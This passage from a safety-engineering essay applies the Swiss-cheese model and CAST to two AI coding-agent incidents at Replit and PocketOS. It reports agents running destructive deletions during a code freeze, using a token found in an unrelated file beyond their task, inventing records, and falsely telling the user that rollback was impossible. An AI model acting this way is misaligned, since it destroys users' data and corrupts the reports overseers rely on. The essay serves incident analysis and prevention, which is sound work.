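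| Backups | Yes, according to Masad | Held |
| Rollback | Yes | Held when Lemkin tried it, after the agent had told him it was impossible |

Separation and limits on tools were missing altogether, so it would be odd to say they had holes. Hopkins thinks major accidents usually happen because barriers that people thought were in place were not, and rarely because of an extremely improbable coincidence. SaaStr's surprise at discovering the shared database fits that description well.

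The last two rows may also describe one defence. A rollback needs a saved copy to return to, and Masad's "backups" with a one-click restore could be the same saved copies that Lemkin used. If so, Lemkin had only one mechanism protecting him from permanent data loss.

A chain of whys would probably have missed that mechanism, because it traces what went wrong back from a loss and leaves out defences that worked. Yet this defence prevented the permanent loss of the project's data, and Replit would want to know how close it came to failing. The agent's false statement about rollback threatened it, because if Lemkin had believed the statement for longer, he might have rebuilt the database from scratch and let the saved copies expire.

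However, the table can mislead unless its author states which loss it concerns. If the loss is permanent data loss, one layer held and the incident was a near miss, so Replit could truthfully say that its safeguards had worked. But if the loss is a live app with no data in it, backups come too late to prevent it and every earlier defence was missing or failed, so Lemkin could truthfully say that the safeguards had not worked.

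Hopkins calls the failures in such a table "but-for" causes, which are causes in the everyday sense, and recommends keeping those that somebody can control. This is a better stopping rule than asking "why" about five times. Applied here with some common sense, it would keep the missing separation and drop Lemkin's decision to start the project, which he could have controlled but nobody would want to prevent.

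### The arithmetic of independence

Several imperfect defences can give good protection if they fail independently. The numbers below are illustrative and were not measured on any agent.

Suppose three layers of defence each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 of the time, or once in 1,000. If two of them always fail together and the third still fails independently, the two give no more protection than one, and harm gets through 1/10 × 1/10 of the time, or once in 100. The risk is ten times higher, although each layer is as reliable as before.

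Partial dependence gives a figure in between. If the second layer fails in half the cases where the first does, all three layers fail together once in 200 cases (1/10 × 1/2 × 1/10). A company that tested each layer separately would measure a failure rate of one in ten for each in all three situations, so it could not tell which situation it was in.

The value of adding a layer also depends on whether it fails independently of the others. A fourth layer that always fails along with the first two leaves the risk at one in 100, while an independent fourth layer with the same failure rate brings it down to one in 1,000.

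For Replit, the four defences against the deletion would be the freeze, the approval rule, limits on tools and separation. If all four existed and failed independently, each one time in ten as in the same illustrative figures, the risk would be one in 10,000. But the limits on tools and the separation were missing, which left only the two written rules. If those rules always fail together, the risk is one in ten.

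### The same reader, actor and reporter

The two written rules probably tend to fail together. In a hospital, one nurse may prepare a drug and another check it, so the second has some chance of noticing what the first overlooked. In Lemkin's project, one language model read both the freeze and the approval rule, chose the command and reported the result. If the harness failed to pass on the file containing the written directive, the model would have lost every rule in it at once. If the model mistook a full database for an empty one, it would have had little reason to consider a command destructive or ask permission to run it.

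The reports matter because the human supervisor relies on them to check the agent's work. Lemkin could object only to what he could see, and by his account he did not see the deletion until a batch job failed. The supervisor and the agent were not fully separate slices, because the supervisor learned about the work largely from the agent.

This kind of dependence predates AI. Reason's example of active failures is Chernobyl, where the operators switched off one safety system after another, so one group opened holes in several slices. An agent is a more extreme case because it often works with nobody else present.

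This argument is based on how agents work, not on measurements, and it may be stronger for some rules than for others. A developer could test it by running an agent several hundred times under two rules and comparing how often it breaks the second rule overall with how often it does so in runs where it has already broken the first. Similar rates would mean the two rules fail almost independently. A second copy of the same language model, acting as a reviewer, might also help because it would start from different text. It might share the first copy's blind spots, though, and a developer would need to measure that too.

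A permission that the database server checks is clearly independent of both written rules, because Claude is not the one applying it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A case from 2026 is a harder test of Reason's model, because the company had more defences than Lemkin did. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups stored with it. The cloud provider Railway hosted both, and the agent deleted them with one call to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs send it commands.

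The deletion seems to have happened on Friday 24 April. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes a post of 25 April in which the founder, Jer Crane, dates the deletion to "yesterday afternoon". AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

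The following description of the incident comes from Crane's published account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which Financial Express quotes at length in *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it met a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway.
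3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The token in fact worked for every operation in Railway's API, including deletion, and Crane says that Railway had given him no warning of this.
5. Railway's API asked for no confirmation, and the volume went. It held the production data.
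6. The backups went too, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises some caution because part of the story comes from the agent. This caution applies mostly to motive, such as the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The claim about backups has better support, because Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

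Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to Crane on X: "Oh my. That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Masad had said almost the same thing about the Replit deletion nine months earlier. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS had to work from a three-month-old copy. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* attributes the recovery to Railway's off-site disaster backups. That article is a news aggregator's summary, so this explanation is less certain than the recovery itself.

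### Which of PocketOS's defences were really separate

Crane's agent had written rules from two sources, Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own rules for the project. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane's comment that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". Both sets of rules depended on Claude to read and apply them, so a single misjudgment could defeat both. Their joint failure is therefore less surprising than Crane seems to have found it.

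The rules also had a gap. The one the agent quoted in its "confession" forbade destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a call to Railway's API is not a git command. The agent still described the deletion as a breach of the rule, because deleting a volume is far worse than a destructive git command, and anyone with common sense would agree that it broke the spirit of the rule. But the developers who wrote the rule were evidently thinking about code. Copying the rule into more files would have left the same gap.

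The database and its backups were another dependent pair, because they shared a volume. This weakness had nothing to do with language models, and a tired engineer with the same token could have destroyed both just as quickly. The checklist question "Do you have backups?" would not have revealed the problem, since the true answer was yes. If Particle.news is right about the off-site copies, they survived because they were not on the deleted volume.

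The token is a problem for the metaphor itself. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) explains that the holes open and close at random, that harm occurs when they align by chance, and that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. At PocketOS, the agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around it. If an agent tries one slice after another until it finds a hole, the holes need not line up by chance, even if the agent means no harm. The multiplication above would then underestimate the risk, because it assumes that nothing is searching for holes.

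Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that much of the internet blamed Crane, while Crane blamed Cursor and Claude, among others. Who was to blame is a less interesting question once the defences are listed in a table. PocketOS left a powerful token in a file, Railway made the token that powerful and didn't ask for confirmation, and the agent used it. Each of these was necessary for the loss, so none could have caused it alone.

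Reason's model handles the case fairly well, but only if the investigator checks whether each pair of slices shares a reader, a disk or a credential. The familiar drawing has no symbol for these shared dependencies. An easy fix would be to add a column to the table listing whatever else would fail at the same time.

### Do the critics attack the model or the drawing?

Leveson, one of the harshest critics of Reason's model, calls it "simply another version of Heinrich's Domino Model" in a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote. In 1931, H. W. Heinrich compared an accident to five dominoes in a row. The first is a person's ancestry and social environment, the last is the injury, and when the first falls it brings down the rest.

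Hopkins answers this well. A falling domino is enough to knock over the next one, but in Reason's model the failure of one defence normally leaves the next one intact, which is the reason to have more than one. The Replit deletion supports his point, since the failure of the freeze did not cause the lack of separation, and the saved copies survived both. Hopkins wrote his essay for a volume in Reason's honour, so he is unlikely to be neutral, but his argument still holds.

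Leveson also objects that the model assumes independent barriers. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down all the others, but adds that "this is not the fault of the model". That seems only partly right. Reason's theory allows for dependence, because one latent condition may open holes in several defences, as Railway's storage design did. But the drawing shows the slices as unconnected, and somebody who learned the model from it could easily mistake Crane's two sets of rules for two independent defences.

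Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, classes accident models as simple linear, complex linear or systemic. He places Reason's Swiss-cheese model in the middle group because it adds latent conditions but still combines them linearly. Sidney Dekker, also a safety researcher, argues that a static view of an organisation as separable parts leads people to repair the parts and neglect the whole. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* also classes the model as complex linear, and *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still groups it with the domino model as a chain of events.

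Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics have attacked Reason's 2000 diagram and ignored the theory behind it. They cite a version Reason published with colleagues in 1995, which describes an accident as a "loss of control over the risks causing damage" and uses double-headed arrows to show feedback. This is very close to Leveson's idea. However, Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later publication that used this version, so it is hard to blame critics for overlooking it.

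This defence of Reason is persuasive, but it matters less for investigators because most of them know the model through the picture. Perneger showed the drawing without its labels to health professionals who had said they were comfortable with the model. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure, but only half understood the arrow as a path towards an accident, and only 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that mending a hole would improve safety, but few chose adding a barrier. At Replit, two barriers were missing, so adding them was more urgent than mending holes.

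Reason himself made a more modest claim. In a 2006 report for Eurocontrol, written with Jean Pariès and Hollnagel, he agreed that standard scientific methods could not refute the model and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. But if no accident could count against the model, the fact that the Replit deletion fits easily into a table of slices is not evidence for it. The model should therefore be judged by its usefulness, and a later comparison of methods on the Grayrigg train derailment found it still viable.

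Larouzee and Le Coze also suspect that some of the criticism is commercially motivated, since the critics have their own methods to promote. Reason ran a consultancy with Wreathall, so the same suspicion applies to both sides and doesn't show who is right.

Overuse of the model is a more practical worry. Reason warned in 1997 that accident investigation might have come to focus too much on causes remote in time and place from the accident. Others have since complained of a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when an ordinary mistake was the main factor. Concluding that Replit's managers put growth ahead of safety would be an example of this overuse. The conclusion might be true, but Replit has not explained why it chose a shared database.

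The criticism that matters most for the Replit deletion is that the Swiss-cheese model is static. Safeguard's *Pure Reason* says the metaphor offers little on how defences erode, although Reason did once draw a mouse nibbling at a slice. The table above has the same limitation, because it shows Lemkin's defences only as they stood on 17 July. According to one account, the agent was already putting invented people into the real database by 13 July, a visible sign that it could write to live data. The model doesn't explain why this warning led to no change in the agent's access. To find out, an investigator would have to ask who received the warning, how they interpreted it and what they were able to change, which are questions about feedback and control.

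## CAST step by step, applied to the Replit deletion

The Swiss-cheese model doesn't explain why the Replit agent kept its access after it had begun adding invented people to Lemkin's live database. Those records were a warning that changed nothing, which fits more easily into Nancy Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), where an accident is a loss of control over a system. CAST is the procedure for investigating a single incident with STAMP.

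### Safety as control

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) traces her interest in safety to her first week in a computer science department, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called to ask about "software safety" on a torpedo project. She told him she knew nothing about it. By about 2000 she had become discouraged because engineers were diligently carrying out safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. She decided that the problem was the analyses' assumption that accidents happen because components fail.

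Software fits that assumption badly. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, points out that a program doesn't wear out or stop at random, as a pump might. It usually contributes to a loss by doing what its developers intended in circumstances where that is unsafe. Making such a program more reliable would only make it repeat the unsafe behavior more consistently.

In STAMP, people keep a system safe by enforcing safety constraints, which are limits on its behaviour. Leveson's example is that the pressure in a chemical reactor must never exceed a certain value. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when outside conditions are unfavourable. A runaway reaction is a hazard rather than a loss because the operators may still bring it under control.

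A controller is any person, organisation or program that directs something else and receives feedback from it. Examples include an operator who turns down the heat, a program that opens a valve, a manager who decides on staffing and a regulator who inspects the plant. Each acts on a process model, which is what it takes to be true of the thing it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. An operator whose gauge has stuck at a low reading may add heat to a reactor that is already too hot, which is sensible given what he knows.

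Control can therefore break down in several ways. The controller may make a bad decision despite having good information. Its process model may be wrong from the start because of poor training or a flaw in a program. Feedback may be false, late or missing. A valve or a sensor may also break, as in older accident models.

Leveson also defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the usual probability and severity of failures. This is useful for AI agents because nobody knows how often Claude, for example, would disobey a code freeze, but we can still see that Replit had no means of enforcing one. However, a company that can make only one of two fixes would probably want the probabilities as well.

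### How a loss can happen when nothing has broken

In 2014 a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded while operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming the reactors with a liquid, ethylbenzene, which reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, so an automatic system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as intended, but also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it.

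Leveson stresses that the protective devices all worked as designed. The operators added heat to a reactor that was already too hot and did not respond to alarms, which looks bad in hindsight. But they expected alarms and pressure changes during a restart, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had shown this for the original catalyst, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

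Leveson's claim depends on the narrow engineering sense of "failure", in which a component fails when it doesn't do what its designers specified. In ordinary English, too few temperature sensors and a skipped test are failures too. The narrow sense is useful because it separates problems that can be fixed by replacing a part with an identical one from problems that can't, such as those at Moerdijk.

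Some other standard examples are less reliable. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say that the Chernobyl investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure by the operators. James Reason used the same accident to illustrate unsafe acts by operators. An accident that experts describe so differently is weak evidence for either model.

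In the Replit deletion, the database carried out a valid command, the agent's access worked, and the harness passed the command on. Only the language model could be called broken, but it isn't clear what "broken" would mean for a component that follows written instructions most of the time but not always. Anthropic did not intend the deletion, so the idea that software does what its developers intended fits the harness and the database much better than it fits Claude. Still, a platform that is safe only if the model always follows instructions has a design flaw, even if no current model follows them more reliably.

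### The five steps

Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a software developer's summary of Leveson's handbook on the method, divides the work as follows.

1. Assemble basic information. Investigators define the system and its boundary, state the loss, the hazards and the safety constraints, and describe the events without drawing conclusions. They also examine the equipment and note questions to answer later.
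2. Model the control structure, which is the diagram of controllers, their instructions and the feedback they receive.
3. Analyse each component. Investigators establish what each controller contributed to the loss and why it seemed right at the time, given its process model and its circumstances.
4. Find flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, changes over time, culture and economic pressure.
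5. Create an improvement programme, in which named people are responsible for each recommendation and somebody checks whether the changes have worked.

Investigators using CAST still record the chain of events in the first step, but they explain it in later steps. They also add questions at every step up to the fourth, so even an unfinished analysis is useful as a list of things to find out.

### A precedent from the Software Engineering Institute

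Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have already used CAST on an AI incident. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) started with 100 entries from the AI Incident Database and focused on cases where an AI system played a meaningful role and someone suffered, or nearly suffered, tangible harm.

They sorted these incidents into seven losses and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These came mostly from AI systems that move around, and a typical hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance. People also lost their freedom, income or benefits, mainly because of systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The typical hazards there were imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit.

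Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe actions that lead to them may be. This seems right for the Replit deletion. People accidentally deleted live databases long before language models existed, so Replit could have taken most of its safety constraints from ordinary database practice.

The full CAST analysis covers an algorithm that a health system used to select patients for extra care. It automatically enrolled patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Its developers had trained it on insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a substitute for medical need. But Black patients in the United States spend less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Black patients who entered the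 programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

A short investigation might have ended at "the algorithm was biased". Walsh and Schulker treat the algorithm as one of four controllers.

- The administrators approved an algorithm whose workings they could not see, and received no feedback on how well it worked in use.
- The engineers who built it knew little about the medical and social context, had no better measure of need available, and lacked the same feedback.
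- The algorithm predicted future claims, as its training had equipped it to do.
- The doctors trusted it, had no part in the automatic enrolments, and showed a similar bias in their own assignments.

In the fourth step, they found that the algorithm had a lot of authority, that nobody was monitoring its decisions, and that the doctors and administrators had knowledge the engineers needed. They recommended involving such experts in the design, predicting something closer to health, publishing anonymised results, and considering other ways to divide the work between doctors and the algorithm. They warned that a human reviewer would help only if they did not have the same bias.

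The example is limited evidence for CAST because researchers had already published the explanation of the bias in 2019. The CAST analysis adds to that explanation by identifying the missing feedback and the separation between those who built the algorithm and those who understood the patients. The example is also a weak precedent for the Replit case because the algorithm was not an agent. It produced a score for each patient, had no tools to choose between, and could not tell a doctor anything false about what it had done.

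### Step one: the loss, the hazards and the constraints

An investigator applying CAST to the Replit deletion must first define the loss. In this case, Lemkin's live app lost its business contacts until he restored them, and for a time he believed they were gone for good. The system boundary includes Lemkin, the agent and Replit.

| Hazard | Safety constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change or delete live records without Lemkin's approval | Development work must not change live records unless Lemkin has approved the change | Not enforced |
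| Lemkin has a false picture of his data or of his means of recovering it | Lemkin must be able to learn promptly what has changed and whether he can undo it | Not enforced |
| Live records exist without a copy that Lemkin can restore | Lemkin must always have a copy he can restore | Enforced |

Each constraint is little more than its hazard negated, which is also how Walsh and Schulker wrote theirs. This wording is useful, though it seems almost too simple, because it leaves open who should enforce the constraint. "The agent must obey the freeze" would have assigned enforcement to the language model before the analysis began.

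The first hazard existed before 17 July, from the moment real contacts entered a database that the agent could write to. It would have existed even if the agent had never misbehaved. The invented people were a sign of this hazard, and the deletion was the loss that followed.

Investigators next examine the equipment. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky, which Paul Nelson, a pilot at the airline, analysed with CAST. He listed no failures of the aircraft, and under unsafe interactions he noted that it took off from the wrong runway, which was too short for it. The entry for Replit's database would similarly list no reported failure and one unsafe interaction, a development session deleting live records. Masad's public statement supports this.

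### Step two: the control structure

The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture advises starting with the physical process, adding whatever controls it directly, and then adding further controllers as needed to explain the poor controls already on the diagram. Built this way, Replit's structure has five controllers above the database.

| Controller | What it directs, and how | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
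| Replit's management | The product and engineering teams, through priorities, budgets and release decisions *(inferred)* | Internal reports *(inferred)* and customers' public complaints |
| Replit's product and engineering teams | The harness and the database set-up, by deciding what the agent can do, which versions of an app share a database, and what documentation the agent gets | Bug reports, support requests and usage data *(inferred)* |
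| Lemkin | The agent, through requests, the freeze and the approval rule; the database, through rollback | The agent's messages, the app itself and a batch job |
| Harness | The text that the language model receives and the commands that reach the database | The model's output and the database's results |
| Agent (the language model) | The database, through commands that the harness carries out | Whatever results and messages the harness passes back |

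In this structure, the harness carries commands down and results up, as a valve and a gauge do in a chemical plant. But it could block a command, so it is also a controller.

Deciding how much detail to include is hard. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried CAST with its staff, one point of confusion was keeping the analysis at the appropriate level, which it associates with beginners who are experts on detail. Five controllers are enough here, because each could have enforced a constraint or arranged for something else to do so, though a Replit engineer might well want to draw every service between the chat window and the disk.

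The advice to add controllers as required is also CAST's stopping rule, and it is not very strict. Nelson's diagram for the Comair crash has ten organisations and groups, including the company that published the airport charts. By the same logic, Anthropic belongs in the Replit structure, since it trained the language model and could have told Replit how reliably Claude follows instructions. It is missing from the table only because no public account describes the exchanges between the two companies. Regulators and investors are missing too. So a CAST investigator also stops at a chosen boundary, but writes it down in the first step, so critics can object to it.

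### Step three: why each controller acted as it did

The agent was responsible for building the app within Lemkin's written limits. It deleted live records and then told him that he could not get them back. We can ask how each action followed from the agent's design, though we can't say that either "made sense to it". A language model generates its next command from the text in front of it. If that text included a query that returned nothing and a message reporting "No changes detected", as the agent later claimed, a destructive command could have looked harmless. This is an inference from weak evidence. The false statement about rollback is easier to explain. Masad said that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation, and without it a model would probably rely on what is usually true of deleted databases, that nobody can restore them without a backup. This is also an inference,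 but it rests on information from Replit rather than the agent's account of itself.

The harness was responsible for carrying out only the agent's commands and for refusing any that broke a limit. It carried out a deletion during a freeze. Leveson writes that a program's process model may consist of the variables it uses to make decisions. Given SaaStr's account of the unenforceable freeze and the shared database, the harness seems to have had no variable that recorded whether a freeze was on, and no way to distinguish a test record from a real one. Nobody outside Replit has seen the code, but on this evidence the harness could not have refused the command because of the freeze or because the records were real.

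Lemkin was responsible for deciding what the app should do and when changes should stop. He relied on a written freeze, kept real contacts in the project after the agent had begun inventing people, and believed for a while that rollback was impossible. Saying that he should have moved the contacts elsewhere would risk hindsight bias. Ecosyste.ms lists "should have" among the phrases that suggest it, and the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture advises assuming that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. By his own account, Lemkin did not know that the agent could reach live data. Replit also sold its product to people who describe software in plain English, and they can't be expected to ask how many databases an app uses. Lemkin could have inferred from the invented people that the agent was able to write to live data. His posts suggest that he took them as evidence of dishonesty instead, which was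 a reasonable reading and led to more written warnings.

Replit's product and engineering teams were responsible for keeping development work away from live data and for giving the agent accurate information about the platform. They released a product with one shared database and an agent that lacked accurate information about rollback. They have not said why. They may have designed the platform for prototypes, where losing data would matter little, or regarded rollback as sufficient protection because it covered the database as well as the code. In either case, separate databases would have seemed like an improvement that could wait. These are guesses, and interviewing the teams might disprove both.

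Management was responsible for deciding which risks Replit would accept before release, and for making sure warnings reached someone who could act on them. It contributed to the loss by offering the product in this state. The public record doesn't include its reasons. Masad wrote that the deletion should never be possible, but his public apology doesn't show whether he was unaware that it was possible or knew and underestimated the risk. Leveson had the same problem in analyzing the Moerdijk accident, because she worked from the official report and could only guess at some of management's reasons. She says investigators who had taken a control view at the time could have asked the designers why they made their decisions.

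These explanations therefore get weaker toward the top of the control structure. The account of the harness rests on statements from both sides, while the account of management is almost empty. This seriously limits any CAST analysis by outsiders, because the upper levels are where CAST is supposed to find more than the other methods.

### Step four: flaws in the structure as a whole

Lemkin relied largely on the agent to report on its own work, a feedback flaw that is already familiar. The failed batch job alerted him because it depended on the data rather than on the agent's messages. Lemkin was posting in public, so someone at Replit could have learned of the invented people before 17 July, but we don't know whether anyone did.

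The main flaw in coordination was that Lemkin's freeze order reached only the language model. The harness could have blocked a command, but nothing converted a sentence in a chat into a limit that the harness or the database would apply. Rollback had a similar flaw. Replit's quick-start guide described the feature correctly, but the agent lacked the relevant documentation when it advised Lemkin on whether he could recover his data. In the Comair case, information also failed to reach the people who needed it. The airport faxed the airline a notice about its taxiways, but the airline's internal processes left it out of the flight's papers.

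The structure also failed to keep up with change. A shared database does little harm while an app contains only test data, and Lemkin's project started as that kind of experiment. At some point he began keeping real contacts in it, and no public account describes any feature of Replit that marked the change. This resembles the Moerdijk accident, where an assumption about the catalyst stopped being true and nobody checked. The comparison is an inference, because Replit may have had a check that failed. But on 20 July, three days after the deletion, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze within seconds, so at least one of the flaws was still there.

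Leveson argues that events are usually unique to one accident, while inadequate controls recur across many. One inadequate control recurred in the deletion at PocketOS nine months later. The platform and the kind of command were different, but again the restrictions reached the language model as text and did not reach the system that carried out the deletion.

The handbook's other headings for this step include culture, economics and the system for storing safety information. These have to stay blank for Replit. An analyst could easily fill them with remarks about start-ups that grow too fast, but readers couldn't check those remarks.

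A good five whys analysis and a table of defences also find the missing separation of databases. How the freeze instruction reached the agent and the change from prototype to live app are harder to find with those methods, because neither is a failed component or an event. These two findings would also give Replit's improvement programme, the fifth step of CAST, more to work on than a single barrier.

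### Questions that only Replit could answer

A CAST investigator inside the company would take these questions into interviews and logs.

- Which command removed the records, and what had the agent done immediately before it?
- What text did the language model receive at that point, and did it include the freeze and the written directive?
- Could the harness hold back a destructive command for approval, and if so, why did it not do so?
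- Who decided that the preview, development and live versions would share a database, and what did they assume about the data that customers would keep there?
- Had other customers reported that agents were changing live data, and who read the reports?
- Did anyone at Replit see Lemkin's complaints about invented people before 17 July, and could that person have restricted the agent?
- Who was responsible for the documentation that the agent received, and how did information about rollback come to be missing?
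- What had management heard about these risks when it approved the release?

Anthropic could help with the second question because it may have stored the model's inputs for a time. The other questions are about decisions and records inside Replit.

### Does a language model have a process model?

Leveson describes two kinds of process model: a person's mental model and the variables in an ordinary program, which an engineer can read. A language model has neither in any obvious sense. Its output may include the statement that a database is empty, but we can't assume that this reports a belief that guided the command. If a language model has no process model we can examine, the third step seems to fail for the component that makes an AI agent incident different from other accidents.

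One reply is to drop the concept for the language model and describe what its developers built it to do. Walsh and Schulker did this with the health-care algorithm, attributing no beliefs to it and explaining its errors by the fact that it predicted claims rather than needs. This works well for an algorithm with one narrow task. But for Claude, "it generates likely text" would explain the deletion and every harmless command equally well.

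A better reply is to treat the process model as a claim about how the agent responds to feedback, which an investigator can test without deciding whether the language model has beliefs. Replit could replay the session many times with an accurate count of the live records added to the agent's input. If the deletions stopped, it would be reasonable to say that the agent had acted on a false picture of the database, and the remedy would be better feedback. If the agent kept deleting records at the same rate, the false picture would not explain the deletions, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

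This reply doesn't solve a related problem, which is that CAST investigators presume people act in good faith. Kroll and colleagues recommend the same presumption for anyone who operates or manages a system. It is sound for pilots and nurses, who rarely want an accident, but developers have no such reason to extend it to an agent, because training can produce models that cheat on tests. An investigator who always looks for an innocent misunderstanding could miss cheating. CAST does allow for such a finding, since the investigator could then add the company that trained the model as a controller and ask what feedback it had about cheating. But investigators should test the agent itself rather than presume its good faith.

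### A thorough analysis is not proof of safety

The analysis above, with its tables, five controllers and list of questions, could easily give the impression that the problem is under control. Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", activities that people carry out without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. Their main targets are audits and documentation that focus on a single model. They favour the systems approach and rely heavily on Leveson's work, so they are not opponents of CAST. But a company could turn CAST into a ritual as easily as an audit.

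Leveson has made a similar complaint about safety assurance, in which engineers try to show that a finished design is safe. She cites the official report on the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan, which found that the people assuring the aircraft had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. Her defenders could add that CAST starts from a loss, so its users can't begin by assuming that the system is safe. The fifth step also includes a check on whether the changes worked.

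That check is easy to leave out. Walsh and Schulker, for example, say they showed how CAST can help create safer systems after a loss. Their slides present four sensible recommendations but no evidence that a health system adopted them or that patient selection became fairer, so they showed only that CAST can produce recommendations.

STAMP encourages some overconfidence. Ecosyste.ms states that the model omits no causes. This may be true in the sense that an investigator can describe any cause as a control problem, since a loss always means that some constraint was not enforced. But being able to describe every cause this way doesn't help an investigator notice a particular one. Evidence that STAMP is correct has to come from whether investigators who use CAST find more, and whether their recommendations prevent more accidents. As with Reason's model, a good fit with the Replit deletion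 is not evidence of this.

### Avoiding blame does not settle who is liable

"Blame is for the courts," according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. The reason given in the Ecosyste.ms summary of the handbook is that people who expect blame often hide important information, so investigators learn less. But a customer who has lost data may want compensation, and he can't tell whom to ask for it from a list of five controllers who had understandable reasons for their actions.

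CAST's defenders can answer that it was never meant to decide whether Replit owed Lemkin anything. That would depend on Replit's contract with him and on the law, neither of which appears in a control structure. A court might also find against a company whose engineers had all acted sensibly, or excuse one whose engineers had not. An investigator who tried to answer the court's questions as well would probably do both jobs worse.

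I think this reply is correct but incomplete, because when causes are spread over many controllers, they can all use that to avoid responsibility.

 

Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations can also shift responsibility in the opposite direction, onto whoever was closest to the incident. In 2018 an automated Uber car killed a cyclist its software had failed to recognise, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Lemkin was in the driver's position in the Replit case, and people asked him why he had let the agent use production data.

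The control structure gives some protection against both outcomes because it assigns a responsibility to every controller before anyone discusses excuses. Leveson adds authority and accountability, so an investigator can ask whether the person responsible for a constraint also had the means to enforce it. Lemkin did not have the means to enforce the freeze, and Replit's teams could have built them. A lawyer for Lemkin would find that useful, but it would not decide the case, because "responsibility" here means what an analyst thinks the constraint requires, which may differ from a legal duty.

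The harder conflict is over information. To improve the analysis, Replit would have to answer the eight questions above candidly, and a customer's lawyer could quote the answers. A company can promise not to punish its engineers for what they tell an investigator, but it has no such promise from its customers, which may be one reason companies publish apologies more readily than investigations.

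## What each method recommends

The findings on the Replit deletion point to different changes by different people. The table pairs each finding with the remedy that follows most naturally from it. These remedies are inferences, because nobody seems to have published an investigation of the deletion using any of these methods.

| Method | Finding | Remedy | Who must act | What stays unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
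| Five whys, first chain | The model ignored its instructions | A stricter prompt, or another model | Lemkin or Replit; Anthropic, if the model needs retraining | The agent can still write to live records |
| Five whys, second chain | The freeze was only text, and the agent could write to the production database | Take away the agent's write access | Replit's engineers | The agent's false advice about rollback |
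| Root-cause analysis | Nothing separated development from live data; missing documentation made the disruption worse | Separate databases; documentation for the agent | Replit's engineers and documentation writers | Anything the team thinks it can't change, such as how Replit approves releases |
| Swiss-cheese model | Two defences were missing, and two written rules probably failed together | Separate databases; an approval step that the harness enforces; a backup stored elsewhere | Replit's engineers | Why the invented people in the live database led to no change |
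| CAST | Nothing enforced the limit on changes to live records, and Lemkin learned about his data mainly from the agent | Separate databases; a freeze that the harness enforces; a list of changes taken from the database itself; a check when an app starts to hold real data; a rule for releasing agents that can write to such data | Replit's engineers, product team and management | The model's tendency to run destructive commands, unless Anthropic joins the investigation |

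Four of the five rows include some way of keeping the agent away from live records, so the choice of method affects the main remedy less than one might expect from the rival theories of accidents. It matters more for what the team does next. Only the CAST row includes a remedy for management.

The recommendation in the root-cause row is the hardest to predict. A team whose fishbone diagram included permissions would probably recommend separate databases. But hospital teams have often recommended only reminders and training, and a software team could similarly just add more instructions in capital letters to replit.md.

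### What Replit changed

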